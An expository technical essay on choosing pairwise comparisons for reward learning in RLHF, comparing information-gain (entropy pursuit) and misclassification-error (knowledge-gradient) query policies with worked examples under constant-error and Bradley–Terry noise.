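# Choosing Pairwise Comparisons for Reward Learning: Information Gain versus Prediction Error

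## Learning a reward function from pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a function that takes something a person could judge, such as a written answer or a robot's path, and returns a number for how good it is. Developers of language models fit a reward model to human judgments, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments are mostly pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two options and says which is better. Each comparison costs money, so it matters which pairs the rater sees, and there is more than one reasonable way to measure how useful a pair is.

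Comparisons are popular because people find them easy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that raters can often compare two candidate answers far more easily than they can write an ideal one, and that qualities like tone have no single correct version to write. Scoring answers one at a time is the obvious alternative, but calibration is a problem because one rater's 4 may not mean the same as another's, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that when annotators scored single items for aesthetic judgments, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.71 to 0.87 with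 scores and 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons. This gain is modest and comes from a single domain, but it agrees with older survey research reviewed in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), in which forced choices gave more differentiated preferences and fewer extreme scores.

This data is expensive. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and larger projects cost millions. *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course adds that nearly everyone reduces the resulting judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which leaves at most one bit of information per comparison. Machines now do some of the judging. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model as the judge, partly to cut annotation costs. Human raters still do some of it too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in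 September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers.

When raters can compare only a limited number of pairs, the choice of pairs matters. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that when little human effort was available, pairs chosen adaptively gave better estimates of preferences than random pairs. There is less agreement on what makes a pair good. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, favours near-ties, arguing that they are the most ambiguous. Comparing such criteria properly requires a specific model of the reward and of the rater.

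### The linear reward model

Describe each option by a list of numbers, its features, and write the list as x. A linear reward function is a weighted sum of the features,

r(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

where the weight vector w is unknown and the comparisons are meant to reveal it. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses this model for robot trajectories. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, use it for a person choosing among alternatives such as academic papers. It is less restrictive than it looks, since the features can be anything. In a reward model for text they are usually the internal representation that a language model computes for an answer, 4,096 numbers in the case of LLaMA 7B.

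Suppose a rater compares written answers to the same question, and each answer has three features: accuracy, brevity and politeness, in that order. Answer A is accurate but wordy, with features (3, 1, 2). Answer B is middling on all three, with features (2, 2, 2). Answer C is accurate and fairly short but a little curt, with features (3, 2, 1).

The rater truly prefers whichever option has the higher reward, so this preference depends on the reward gap, w · (x_A − x_B). The feature difference between A and B is (1, −1, 0), which makes the gap the weight on accuracy minus the weight on brevity, so a rater who gives accuracy more weight than brevity prefers A.

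Each possible weight vector is a point in space. The points where the gap is zero form a plane (a hyperplane, with more than three features), which passes through the origin because a rater whose weights are all zero is indifferent to everything. Weight vectors on one side of the plane favour A, and those on the other side favour B. Asking a rater to compare A and B therefore amounts to asking which side their weights are on. The feature difference between A and B sets the plane's angle, so choosing a pair means choosing that angle.

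Pairwise comparisons cannot fully determine the reward function. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the constant. Multiplying w by a positive number keeps it on the same side of every plane, so true preferences reveal its direction but not its length.

### Two models of the rater's answers

Raters make mistakes, and the learner needs a formula for how often. The simplest is constant-error noise, with an error rate ε:

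P(rater picks A) = 1 − ε if the gap favours A, and ε if it favours B.

One noise model assumes that the rater errs equally often on every pair, hard or easy. Pallone and colleagues call it a symmetric noise channel. In their version, the rater gives the true preference with some probability, set to 0.7 in their simulations, and otherwise picks at random. Half of the random picks are right by chance, so the rater is wrong 15% of the time. The examples below use the same error rate.

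The usual choice in RLHF is Bradley–Terry noise, named after a 1952 paper by two statisticians:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is A's reward minus B's.

The Bradley–Terry model describes a rater who is close to guessing when two options have nearly equal rewards and becomes reliable as the gap between them grows. The rater has a 50% chance of picking A when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2 and 98% when it is higher by 4. The length of the weight vector matters under this model because doubling every weight doubles every gap, which makes the rater more consistent. Real comparison data may fit neither this formula nor the previous one, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may not fit Bradley–Terry in particular.

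### One Bayesian update

The learner's belief is a probability distribution over weight vectors. After each answer, the learner updates this distribution using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that a rater with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

Let u be the share of the belief on A's side of the plane. With constant-error noise, if the rater picks A, the update multiplies the belief on A's side by 0.85 and the belief on B's side by 0.15, then divides both by the overall chance of that answer, 0.85u + 0.15(1 − u). Pallone and colleagues prove this for any belief that has a density and for any number of options.

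In the running example, the belief covers only four weight vectors, each with probability one quarter. A realistic belief would cover the whole space of weight vectors, but the steps are the same. The first vector, (3, 1, 0), describes a rater who puts accuracy first and does not care about politeness. The table shows what happens when the rater picks A over B.

| Weights (accuracy, brevity, politeness) | Gap, A minus B | Belief before | After "A", constant error of 15% | After "A", Bradley–Terry |
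|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | +2 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.440 |
| (2, 1, 3) | +1 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.366 |
| (1, 2, 3) | −1 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.134 |
| (1, 3, 0) | −2 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.060 |

Half of the belief was on A's side, so the answer had a probability of one half, and the multipliers are 1.7 and 0.3. A's side now holds 85% of the belief. No candidate drops out, because the answer might have been a slip. Constant-error noise also leaves the relative probabilities of the two vectors on each side unchanged, whereas Bradley–Terry noise moves belief from (2, 1, 3) towards (3, 1, 0), because a rater with the larger gap was more likely to pick A. Under Bradley–Terry noise, a single answer therefore carries some information about how strongly the rater prefers A.

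### Choosing the next pair

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For a finite list of candidates with probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

in bits. For a belief with a density an integral replaces the sum. The integral version can be negative, so only changes in it have a clear meaning. Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits. After the answer "A", under constant-error noise, the entropy is 1.61 bits, and by symmetry the answer "B" would have left it at 1.61 too.

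The information gain of a comparison is the fall in entropy that the learner should expect from asking it, averaged over the possible answers:

I(w; answer) = H(w) − H(w | answer).

The second term is the average entropy of the updated belief. The whole quantity is the mutual information between the weights and the answer, called "mutual" because knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer by the same amount on average. For A against B it is 2 − 1.61 = 0.39 bits.

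The average is necessary because a particular answer can make the belief more spread out. Suppose the learner asks the rater to compare A and B a second time, and the rater, who first picked A, now picks B. The two answers cancel, so the belief returns to one quarter on each candidate and the entropy rises from 1.61 back to 2 bits. This happens about a quarter of the time. Otherwise the rater picks A again and the entropy falls. Averaged over both outcomes, the repeat reduces the entropy by 0.21 bits.

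The learner can expect to learn more by comparing C with B. Their feature difference is (1, 0, −1), so the comparison tests whether accuracy outweighs politeness. It separates (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) from the other two vectors. After the first answer, each pair holds exactly half of the belief, so the expected gain is again 0.39 bits, nearly double that of the repeat. Comparing B with an answer that is worse on every feature would gain nothing under constant-error noise, since all four candidates already rank B higher.

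A query policy chooses the next comparison to ask based on the comparisons and answers so far. An ideal policy would plan the whole series of questions, allowing for every sequence of answers, but the number of sequences doubles with each question. Most practical policies are greedy instead. They score each available pair by the expected benefit of a single answer, ask about the pair with the best score, update the belief with the answer, and repeat.

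The available pairs depend on the setting. Often the learner must draw pairs from a fixed pool of options. The three answers above make three pairs, whereas the 13,108 physics papers in the simulations by Pallone and colleagues make about 86 million, too many to score one by one before every question. In other settings, the learner can construct any pair. If the features can vary freely within some region, the difference between two options can point in any direction, so the learner can set the plane at any angle.

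This freedom causes practical problems. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) points out that when robot trajectories are built by continuous optimization and the learner prepares several questions at once, the optimizer may return nearly the same pair several times. The paper instead samples a finite set of pairs and chooses among those. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) shows a pair of driving trajectories built for high information gain. They were informative about avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, but neither looked like anything a driver would do. The paper therefore shows people only trajectories that are optimal for some weight vector. Written answers are closer to the fixed pool, because a developer can sample more of them from a language model but cannot easily generate one with an accuracy of exactly 3 and a brevity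 of exactly 1.

In either setting, a greedy policy needs a score, and information gain is only one candidate. People who train a reward model usually want it to predict preferences on pairs the rater has not seen, which suggests scoring a comparison by how much its answer should reduce errors in those predictions. Entropy does not depend on which predictions will matter. Suppose every later pair trades one point of accuracy against one point of brevity. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 3) then give the same prediction each time, so an answer that separates them lowers the entropy without preventing any mistakes. Later pairs are rarely so uniform, and with a wider mix the two scores may well favour the same questions. Does the pair that most reduces entropy also most reduce later errors?

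## Choosing the comparison with the largest information gain

Entropy is the easier of the two scores to analyse. Under constant-error noise, a comparison's information gain depends only on how evenly it splits the belief. If the learner can also always build an evenly split pair, no policy reduces entropy faster than always asking about such a pair. Both results need assumptions that may not hold for real comparison data.

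### Origins of the criterion

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the criterion in 1956 for choosing scientific experiments. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) restates Lindley's rule, which is to run the experiment with the greatest expected gain in information and continue until the total reaches a preset level. Researchers have reinvented the rule many times since. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, list six other names for it, including "entropy testing" and "generalized binary search".

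David MacKay brought the criterion into machine learning in 1992, and later advised choosing measurements whose outcomes are as close as possible to equally likely. In 2011 Neil Houlsby and colleagues applied it to preferences, in a method they called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). They modelled a person's utility with a Gaussian process, a flexible prior over functions, instead of a linear reward. Pallone and colleagues thought the method promising in practice but objected that it had no theoretical guarantees, which their own paper tries to provide.

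### Computing the gain

The definition of information gain, H(w) − H(w | answer), is awkward to compute directly. The learner would have to work out an updated belief for every possible answer to every available pair, then measure the entropy of each one, possibly in many dimensions. A rearrangement avoids this. The joint uncertainty about the weights and the answer breaks down in either order:

H(w, answer) = H(w) + H(answer | w) = H(answer) + H(w | answer).

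Moving one term across on each side gives

I(w; answer) = H(w) − H(w | answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | w).

The right-hand side contains only entropies of the answer, and the answer has just two possible values. If one of them has probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1.

H(answer) measures how unpredictable the answer is to the learner. H(answer | w) measures how unpredictable the answer would be to someone who knew the weights, averaged over the learner's belief about them. The difference is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the weights. It is large when the candidate weight vectors make confident predictions that contradict each other, which is why Houlsby's name for the method includes "disagreement".

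The four candidate weight vectors from the running example show the calculation for A against B under Bradley–Terry noise.

| Weights | Gap, A minus B | Chance that the rater picks A | Entropy of the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | +2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| (2, 1, 3) | +1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| (1, 2, 3) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| (1, 3, 0) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The average chance of picking A is one half, so H(answer) is 1 bit. H(answer | w) is the average of the last column, 0.68 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.32 bits. The same calculation for C against B gives 0.38 bits.

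A realistic belief covers infinitely many weight vectors, so the learner works with a random sample of them. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the sampled formula for robot trajectories. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw M weight vectors from the current belief.
2. For each available pair, calculate the chance that a rater with each sampled weight vector would pick the first option.
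3. Average these M chances and take the entropy of the average. This estimates H(answer).
4. Take the entropy of each chance separately and average the M entropies. This estimates H(answer | w).
5. Subtract the second estimate from the first, and ask about the pair with the largest difference.
6. Update the belief with the rater's answer and return to step 1.

The learner uses the same set of samples for every pair, and it updates the belief only for the answer that the rater actually gives. The estimate tends to be slightly low because h is concave, but with 1,000 independent samples the average shortfall is less than a thousandth of a bit.

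Drawing the sample is the harder part. Pallone and colleagues use a hit-and-run sampler, which starts from one weight vector, picks a random direction and draws the next vector from the line through the first vector in that direction. The planes from earlier comparisons cut this line into segments. Constant-error noise keeps the sampling simple because each past answer multiplies the density on a segment by one of two known numbers.

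The procedure also needs a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues score each pair by subtracting a penalty, such as one for the rater's time, from its information gain, and stop once no pair has a positive score.

### Uncertain answers and informative answers

Without step 4, the learner would ask about the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, even though that answer may reveal nothing about the weights. Suppose the two options are almost identical, so that under Bradley–Terry noise every candidate weight vector gives each option a 50% chance. The answer has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the weights would not make it easier to predict, so the information gain is zero. Bıyık and colleagues contrast this with a pair for which half of the learner's belief is on weights that make one option almost certain to be chosen, and half is on weights that make the other almost certain. The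 learner is equally unsure of the answer there, but gains almost a full bit from hearing it.

Under constant-error noise, the pair with the least predictable answer also has the largest information gain. Someone who knew the weights would know which option the rater truly prefers, and would be unsure only whether this answer is one of the 15% that are wrong. H(answer | w) is therefore h(0.15) = 0.61 bits for every pair, so the gain depends only on H(answer). MacKay's advice to seek equally likely outcomes is exactly right in this setting.

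### Why only the split matters

Pallone and colleagues turn this observation into a theory. Let z be the option the rater truly prefers and y the answer the rater gives. They assume that the weights determine z for any given pair, and that once z is fixed, y doesn't depend on anything else, including the weights and earlier answers. They also assume that the probability of each answer changes with z, so the answers are not pure noise.

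Their Theorem 2 states that an answer carries exactly as much information about the weights as about the true preference. To see why, split the information that y carries about w and z together in two ways:

I(w, z; y) = I(w; y) + I(z; y | w) = I(z; y) + I(w; y | z).

The term I(z; y | w) is zero, because someone who knows the weights already knows the true preference and cannot learn it from the answer. The term I(w; y | z) is zero as well, because once the true preference is known, all that remains in the answer is chance. Removing both terms leaves

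I(w; y) = I(z; y).

The theorem also describes the uncertainty that remains after an answer:

H(w | y) = H(w | z) + H(z | y).

In the running example, learning the true preference between A and B would cut four equally likely candidates to two, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the true preference adds h(0.15) = 0.61 bits. The total is 1.61 bits, the same as the value found earlier by updating the belief directly.

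Theorem 3 then gives the gain as a formula. Let u be the share of the belief on A's side of the plane and ε the error rate. The rater picks A either by preferring A and answering correctly or by preferring B and slipping, so

P(rater picks A) = (1 − ε)u + ε(1 − u).

The gain is the entropy of this prediction minus the entropy of the error:

φ(u) = h((1 − ε)u + ε(1 − u)) − h(ε).

Only u and ε appear. The number of features has no effect, and neither does the size of the reward gap or the shape of the belief on either side of the plane. Earlier answers have an effect only through u. For the 15% error rate, the formula gives these gains:

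| Split of the belief | Gain (bits) | Loss compared with a balanced pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.390 | none |
| 45/55 | 0.387 | 1% |
| 40/60 | 0.376 | 4% |
| 30/70 | 0.333 | 15% |
| 15/85 | 0.209 | 46% |
| 5/95 | 0.081 | 79% |

The largest possible expected gain from a single answer is C = 1 − h(ε), here 0.390 bits, and a balanced comparison attains it. This is the channel capacity, the most information a noisy channel can carry per use. The rater is the channel, the true preference is its input, and the answer is its output.

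In the version of the model that Pallone and colleagues use, a rater who is right 85% of the time picks at random on 30% of questions. If the learner could tell which answers were random, it would gain 0.7 bits per balanced question on average. Because it can't tell, it gains only about 0.39 bits.

Their theory also covers questions with more than two options. With the same share of random picks, the capacity rises to 0.663 bits with three options and 0.874 with four. Whether a larger question is worth asking depends on how much longer it takes to answer and whether the rater remains as reliable.

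### Why the greedy policy is optimal

Greedy policies are usually a compromise, since the best question now may leave only poor questions for later. Corollary 4 shows that entropy pursuit can avoid this problem. By the chain rule for information, the total information in K answers is the sum of what each answer adds to the ones before it. Each addition is the gain formula applied to the belief at that point, so

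H(w) − H(w | y₁, …, y_K) = E[φ(u₁) + … + φ(u_K)] ≤ K · C.

Here u₁, u₂, … are the splits of the belief by the first, second and later comparisons, and E is an average over the answers. No policy can exceed K · C, even one that plans the whole series in advance, and a policy reaches this limit only if it uses a balanced comparison every time. Entropy pursuit chooses a balanced pair whenever one is available, so if one is always available, it is optimal for any number of questions.

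The argument therefore requires a balanced pair to exist after every possible series of answers, and one always does if the learner can construct any pair. If 80% of the belief lies on one side of a plane through the origin, rotating the plane by half a turn swaps the two sides and changes that share to 20%. A belief with a density assigns zero probability to any plane, so the share changes continuously and must equal one half at some angle. The learner can then build a balanced pair from two options whose feature difference is perpendicular to the plane at that angle. Theorem 15 extends the result to questions with more options.

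At a 15% error rate, ten balanced comparisons reduce the entropy by 3.9 bits on average. Reducing it by 10 bits takes at least 26 comparisons on average, compared with 10 for a rater who never errs. For an evenly spread belief, a 10-bit reduction shrinks its region to about a thousandth of its volume. Because the gain never falls below 0.390 bits, the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues would never trigger if each comparison had a cost below that.

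### Why near-balance is good enough

A learner with a limited pool, or with only a sample of the belief, will rarely find a perfectly balanced pair. The table shows that this hardly matters: a 45/55 split costs only 1% of the gain. The reason is that φ has its peak at one half, and a smooth curve is flat at its peak. Moving a small distance away costs an amount proportional to the square of the distance. Expanding the gain formula around one half gives

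C − φ(u) ≈ (2α² / ln 2)(u − ½)²,

where α = 1 − 2ε, or 0.7 here. The constant is then about 1.41. A deviation of 0.05 costs 1.41 × 0.0025 = 0.0035 bits, and doubling the deviation makes the loss four times as large.

Corollary 10 replaces the approximation with bounds that hold at every distance. For this error rate, the loss is between 0.83 and 4.71 times the squared deviation. The upper bound is loose for mild imbalances, but it shows that the loss from asking a nearly balanced question is always small.

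The sampled algorithm benefits from this too. With 1,000 independent samples, the estimated split of a balanced pair is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points, and a true imbalance of that size reduces the information gain by less than 0.001 bits. A large pool is also likely to contain a pair close enough to balanced. If 100 pairs had splits spread evenly between 0 and 1, the most balanced pair would typically be within about half a percentage point of an even split.

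### When the pool is finite

Small pools can run out of balanced pairs. In the running example, comparing A with C separates the four candidate weight vectors the same way as comparing C with B. Once the rater has compared A with B and C with B, every available comparison splits the belief 85/15 and yields only 0.21 bits.

Even that figure holds only if the rater judges the pair afresh each time. A person who misjudged A and B once may well do so again. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) calls this persistent noise. If the rater would repeat the earlier answer, asking again provides no information.

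In a finite pool, the greedy choice can also be the wrong one. Imagine nine equally likely weight vectors laid out in a three-by-three grid, a rater who never errs, and time for two questions. The pool contains three comparisons:

- one separates the top row from the other six vectors;
- one separates the left column from the other six;
- one separates the five vectors in the top row or the left column from the remaining four.

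Entropy pursuit starts with the five-against-four comparison because it gains 0.99 bits, while each of the other two gains 0.92. But if the answer points to the group of four, neither of the other comparisons can divide that group. The second question therefore gains only 0.54 bits on average, for a total of 1.53. Asking about the row and then the column would have gained 1.84. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* attributes this weakness to the fact that a sequence may have to start with modest gains to make larger ones possible.

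Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite a much worse case, constructed by Loveland in 1985, in which the greedy policy needs at least n/16 times as many questions as the best policy, where n is the number of candidates. With 1,600 candidates, that is at least 100 times as many.

Why, then, does the greedy policy do well in practice? Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that real pools usually contain something close to a balanced question. Suppose that at every step the learner can find a question for which the chance of each answer is within s of one half. They prove that the greedy policy then needs on average at most

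H / (h(½ + s) − h(ε))

questions to make accurate predictions, where H is the entropy of the initial belief over a finite list of candidates. For 1,000 equally likely candidates and a 15% error rate, the limit is about 26 questions when s is 0.05 and 37 when s is 0.2. On two image datasets, one of birds and one of other animals, the questions that the greedy policy chose stayed within 0.22 and 0.17 of one half.

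The available questions also matter when the learner takes noisy numerical measurements of an unknown signal. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) finds that greedy information gain is not optimal in general, but proves that it is optimal when the allowed measurements include certain key directions.

### When errors depend on the true preference

A rater may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose someone who prefers the first option shown picks it 95% of the time, but someone who prefers the second still picks the first 40% of the time. The theory of Pallone and colleagues covers this case because the answer still depends only on the true preference. The ideal split moves to about 55/45, with more of the belief on the first option, and the capacity is 0.284 bits.

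This split may not be available, even to a learner who can build any pair. Pallone and colleagues describe the limits with half-space depth, the smallest share of the belief that any plane through the origin can cut off. If the depth is δ, the learner can build a pair with any split from δ to 1 − δ and no others. If the belief is symmetric about the origin, as a normal distribution with mean zero is, every plane through the origin cuts it in half, so the depth is one half and the learner can build only balanced pairs.

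Theorem 16 bounds the total shortfall after K questions by a constant times the sum of the squared distances between the ideal split and the nearest available one. (The printed theorem uses the smaller of two constants defined earlier in the paper, but the proof requires the larger.) A balanced pair is always available, so the nearest split is never farther from the ideal than one half is, and the entropy keeps falling at a steady rate. For the rater described above, a balanced pair gains 0.281 bits, 1% less than the ideal 0.284, so this kind of asymmetry is a minor problem for the theory.

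### When errors depend on the pair

Bradley–Terry noise does more damage, because the chance of an error depends on the reward gap, and so on the weights themselves. The term I(w; y | z), which was zero in the proof of Theorem 2, is now positive:

I(w; y) = I(z; y) + I(w; y | z).

In the running example, the gain from comparing A with B is 0.32 bits, of which 0.29 bits are about which option the rater prefers and 0.03 bits are about how strongly.

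Under Bradley–Terry noise, the split no longer determines the gain. C against B is slightly less balanced than A against B but gains more, because one of the candidate raters has a gap of 3 and would answer very reliably. There is also no fixed capacity that the learner can reach with every comparison. As the learner narrows down the weights, the only balanced pairs are those on which the remaining candidates have gaps close to zero, where the rater is close to guessing. If half of the belief gives a gap of +0.1 and half gives −0.1, a perfectly balanced comparison gains only 0.002 bits. Corollary 4 does not apply here, so any guarantee for the greedy policy needs a different proof.

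### The dispute over guarantees

The usual argument for choosing questions greedily relies on submodularity, or diminishing returns. A score for sets of questions is submodular if adding a question to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if adding a question also never lowers the score, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible for a set of the same size. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) applies this result to information gain.

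Bıyık and colleagues relied on the same reasoning in 2019. Their Theorem 2 states that, for a finite pool, the greedy sequence comes within any chosen fraction of the optimal sequence's information if it is allowed to be longer by a logarithmic factor. They prove this by noting that information gain is submodular and citing the standard result. But in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020, journal version 2022), the same five authors and one more write that information gain has no theoretical guarantees because it is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular". Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, who include Bıyık, cite this paper in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) for the statement that no guarantee is known.

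The later statement is correct, because the 1978 result applies to a set of questions that the learner fixes in advance. Entropy pursuit chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and it is compared with the best policy that can do the same. Golovin and Krause (2010) extended the greedy guarantee to such policies under a stronger condition, adaptive submodularity. This condition requires that a question's expected gain never rise as answers come in, whatever those answers are, while ordinary submodularity requires only that the gain not rise on average.

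Repeating the comparison of A with B, with fresh errors each time, shows the gap. After one answer of "A", asking again gains 0.209 bits. Now consider what a further repeat would gain, once the second answer is in:

| Second answer | Probability | Gain from asking a third time (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.745 | 0.050 |
| "B" | 0.255 | 0.390 |
| Average | | 0.137 |

On average the gain falls from 0.209 to 0.137 bits, as submodularity requires. But if the second answer is "B", it cancels the first, and the gain rises to 0.390 bits, which violates adaptive submodularity. This example uses constant errors, so the violation can occur without Bradley–Terry noise. Corollary 4 still holds because its proof doesn't use diminishing returns. It requires only an upper bound on each gain and a question that reaches that bound.

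The greedy policy does have a known guarantee in some other settings. Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) prove in *Sequential Information Maximization* that it gathers close to the maximum information, even with persistent noise, if the noise satisfies a separability condition. They also give examples in which the separability is too small and the greedy policy fails to pick informative questions. Near-ties under Bradley–Terry noise may cause the same problem, because the rater's answer then depends very little on which option is truly better.

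The 2015 result also requires the answers to different questions to be independent once the quantity the learner wants to know is fixed, as Chen, Hassani and Krause explain in their 2016 paper. This holds when the learner wants to know the weights and the rater's errors are independent. It can fail when the learner wants to know something that depends on the weights only indirectly, such as which treatment suits a patient whose tests reveal only the underlying condition. Greedy information gain about such a target can then perform arbitrarily badly. Suppose the learner wants to know only whether a rater's preferences on two unrelated pairs point the same way, and all four combinations are equally likely. Either answer alone gives no information about this, so a greedy learner assigns no value to either question, even though the two answers together settle it if the rater makes no errors.

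The 2016 paper proposes a substitute score that is safe to maximize greedily in these cases. The score's guarantee allows the error rate to differ between questions but not to depend on the weights, so it does not cover Bradley–Terry noise. The paper also shows that an alternative objective, reducing the chance of a wrong prediction, is not adaptive submodular either, and that greedily choosing the question that reduces this chance most can do arbitrarily badly when questions are useful only in combination.

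## Misclassification error and the knowledge-gradient policy

Entropy is hard to interpret as a measure of how well a learner knows someone's preferences, as Pallone and colleagues acknowledge. Ten balanced comparisons lower it by 3.9 bits, but a developer can't tell from that figure how often the reward model will now rank two answers wrongly. Their second measure, misclassification error, gives that frequency. The greedy policy that minimizes it is called the knowledge gradient. It takes far more computation than entropy pursuit, and it can give a question a score of zero even when asking it twice would be well worthwhile.

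### Errors on a random test pair

Suppose the learner has received K answers and now faces a test pair, drawn at random. It has to guess which option the rater truly prefers. Let q be the share of its belief on weight vectors that favour the first option. The best guess is the first option if q is above one half and the second if q is below it, and this guess is wrong with probability min(q, 1 − q). Misclassification error is the average of that probability:

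E_K = E[min(q, 1 − q)].

The average covers both the possible test pairs and the answers the rater might have given before the test. Pallone and colleagues define the error for tests with any number of options, but their simulations use pairs. They also assume that the test pair is drawn independently of everything else, including the rater's weights.

Misclassification error is measured against the rater's true preference, not the answer the rater would give. If this error is e and the rater answers wrongly 15% of the time, the learner's guess disagrees with a fresh answer with probability 0.15 + 0.7e. A developer who checks a reward model against new human judgments would measure an error of at least 15% on average, even from a perfect model. Under constant-error noise, checking against new answers instead of true preferences doesn't change which of two policies looks better.

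The definition also lets the learner guess on each pair separately, so the guesses may be inconsistent with each other. For example, if three equally likely weight vectors rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, the best guesses are A over B, B over C and C over A, each wrong a third of the time. A single reward function can match at most two of these guesses, so its average error is at least 0.44 instead of 0.33. This problem does not arise when the belief is a normal distribution, because the mean weight vector then gives the best guess on every pair.

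### The need for a test distribution

Unlike entropy, misclassification error depends on which test pairs are likely, so someone has to specify how likely each pair is. To see how much this can matter in the running example, suppose the learner has no comparison data yet and may ask one question about the three written answers before the test. The table gives the expected error on each possible test pair after that question.

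| Comparison asked | Test: A or B | Test: C or B | Test: A or C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A with B | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| C with B | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| A with C | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Each of the three comparisons gains 0.39 bits, so entropy pursuit ranks them equally. If the three tests are equally likely, comparing C with B is better than comparing A with B, because its answer also settles the test between A and C. But if more than half of the tests are between A and B, comparing A with B is better.

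A developer may not know the test distribution, because a language model produces different pairs after training than before, and the reward model may later be used for a different group of users. Drawing test pairs from the same pool as the questions is convenient, but it assumes that the pairs the reward model later scores will resemble those in the pool.

### From ranking and selection to preferences

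The knowledge gradient comes from ranking and selection, a problem in which an experimenter has several options of unknown value, such as drug compounds or machine settings, and must find the best one using a fixed number of noisy measurements. Shanti Gupta and Klaus Miescke proposed a one-step rule for this problem in 1996. Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik named it the knowledge gradient and analysed it in 2008.

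The experimenter keeps an estimate of each option's value and will finally choose the option with the highest estimate. The knowledge gradient of measuring option x is the expected rise in that highest estimate:

KG(x) = E[highest estimate after measuring x] − highest estimate now.

The policy measures the option with the largest KG, as if that measurement were the last. It is named for its similarity to steepest ascent, which always takes the step that rises fastest. According to *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a bibliography of work by Powell's group, the 2008 paper shows that the policy is optimal when one measurement remains and that it finds the best option as the number of measurements goes to infinity.

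The first version of the knowledge gradient treated the options as unrelated. According to Powell's *The Knowledge Gradient*, a 2009 paper that won a "Test of Time" award in 2025 allowed a measurement of one option to change the estimates of others. Diana Negoescu then brought the method closer to reward learning by using a linear model to search for drugs. In her model, a compound's performance depends on which groups of atoms sit at which sites, each with an unknown weight, so testing one compound gives information about every compound that shares a group with it. Powell considers the knowledge gradient best suited to expensive experiments, where prior knowledge is worth exploiting and there is no budget for tuning a policy's settings.

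Pallone and colleagues, including Frazier, keep the one-step rule, but the measurement is now a comparison and the final decision is a guess about a random test pair. Their knowledge-gradient policy picks the comparison whose answer is expected to leave the lowest misclassification error, as if the test came right after that answer. They regard planning the whole series of questions as intractable.

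### Scoring a comparison

The policy can use the same kind of random sample of weight vectors as entropy pursuit. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a sample of weight vectors from the current belief, a set of candidate comparisons and a set of test pairs.
2. For each weight vector, record which option it favours in every candidate comparison and every test pair.
3. Take one candidate comparison and suppose that the rater picks the first option. Update the belief accordingly.
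4. Under the updated belief, find the best guess on each test pair and its chance of being wrong. Average these chances over the test pairs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other answer, then average the two errors, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
6. Do the same for every candidate. Ask the comparison with the lowest result, update the belief with the real answer, and start again.

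The learner can skip the rescaling when it updates the belief in step 3. The chance of an answer multiplied by the chance of a wrong guess after it is just the smaller of two joint probabilities, so for one candidate and one test pair

expected error = Σ min(P(answer, first preferred), P(answer, second preferred)),

where the sum covers the rater's two possible answers and "preferred" refers to the test pair. Under constant-error noise, the learner needs only four numbers to calculate this: the shares of belief that favour each combination of options in the two pairs.

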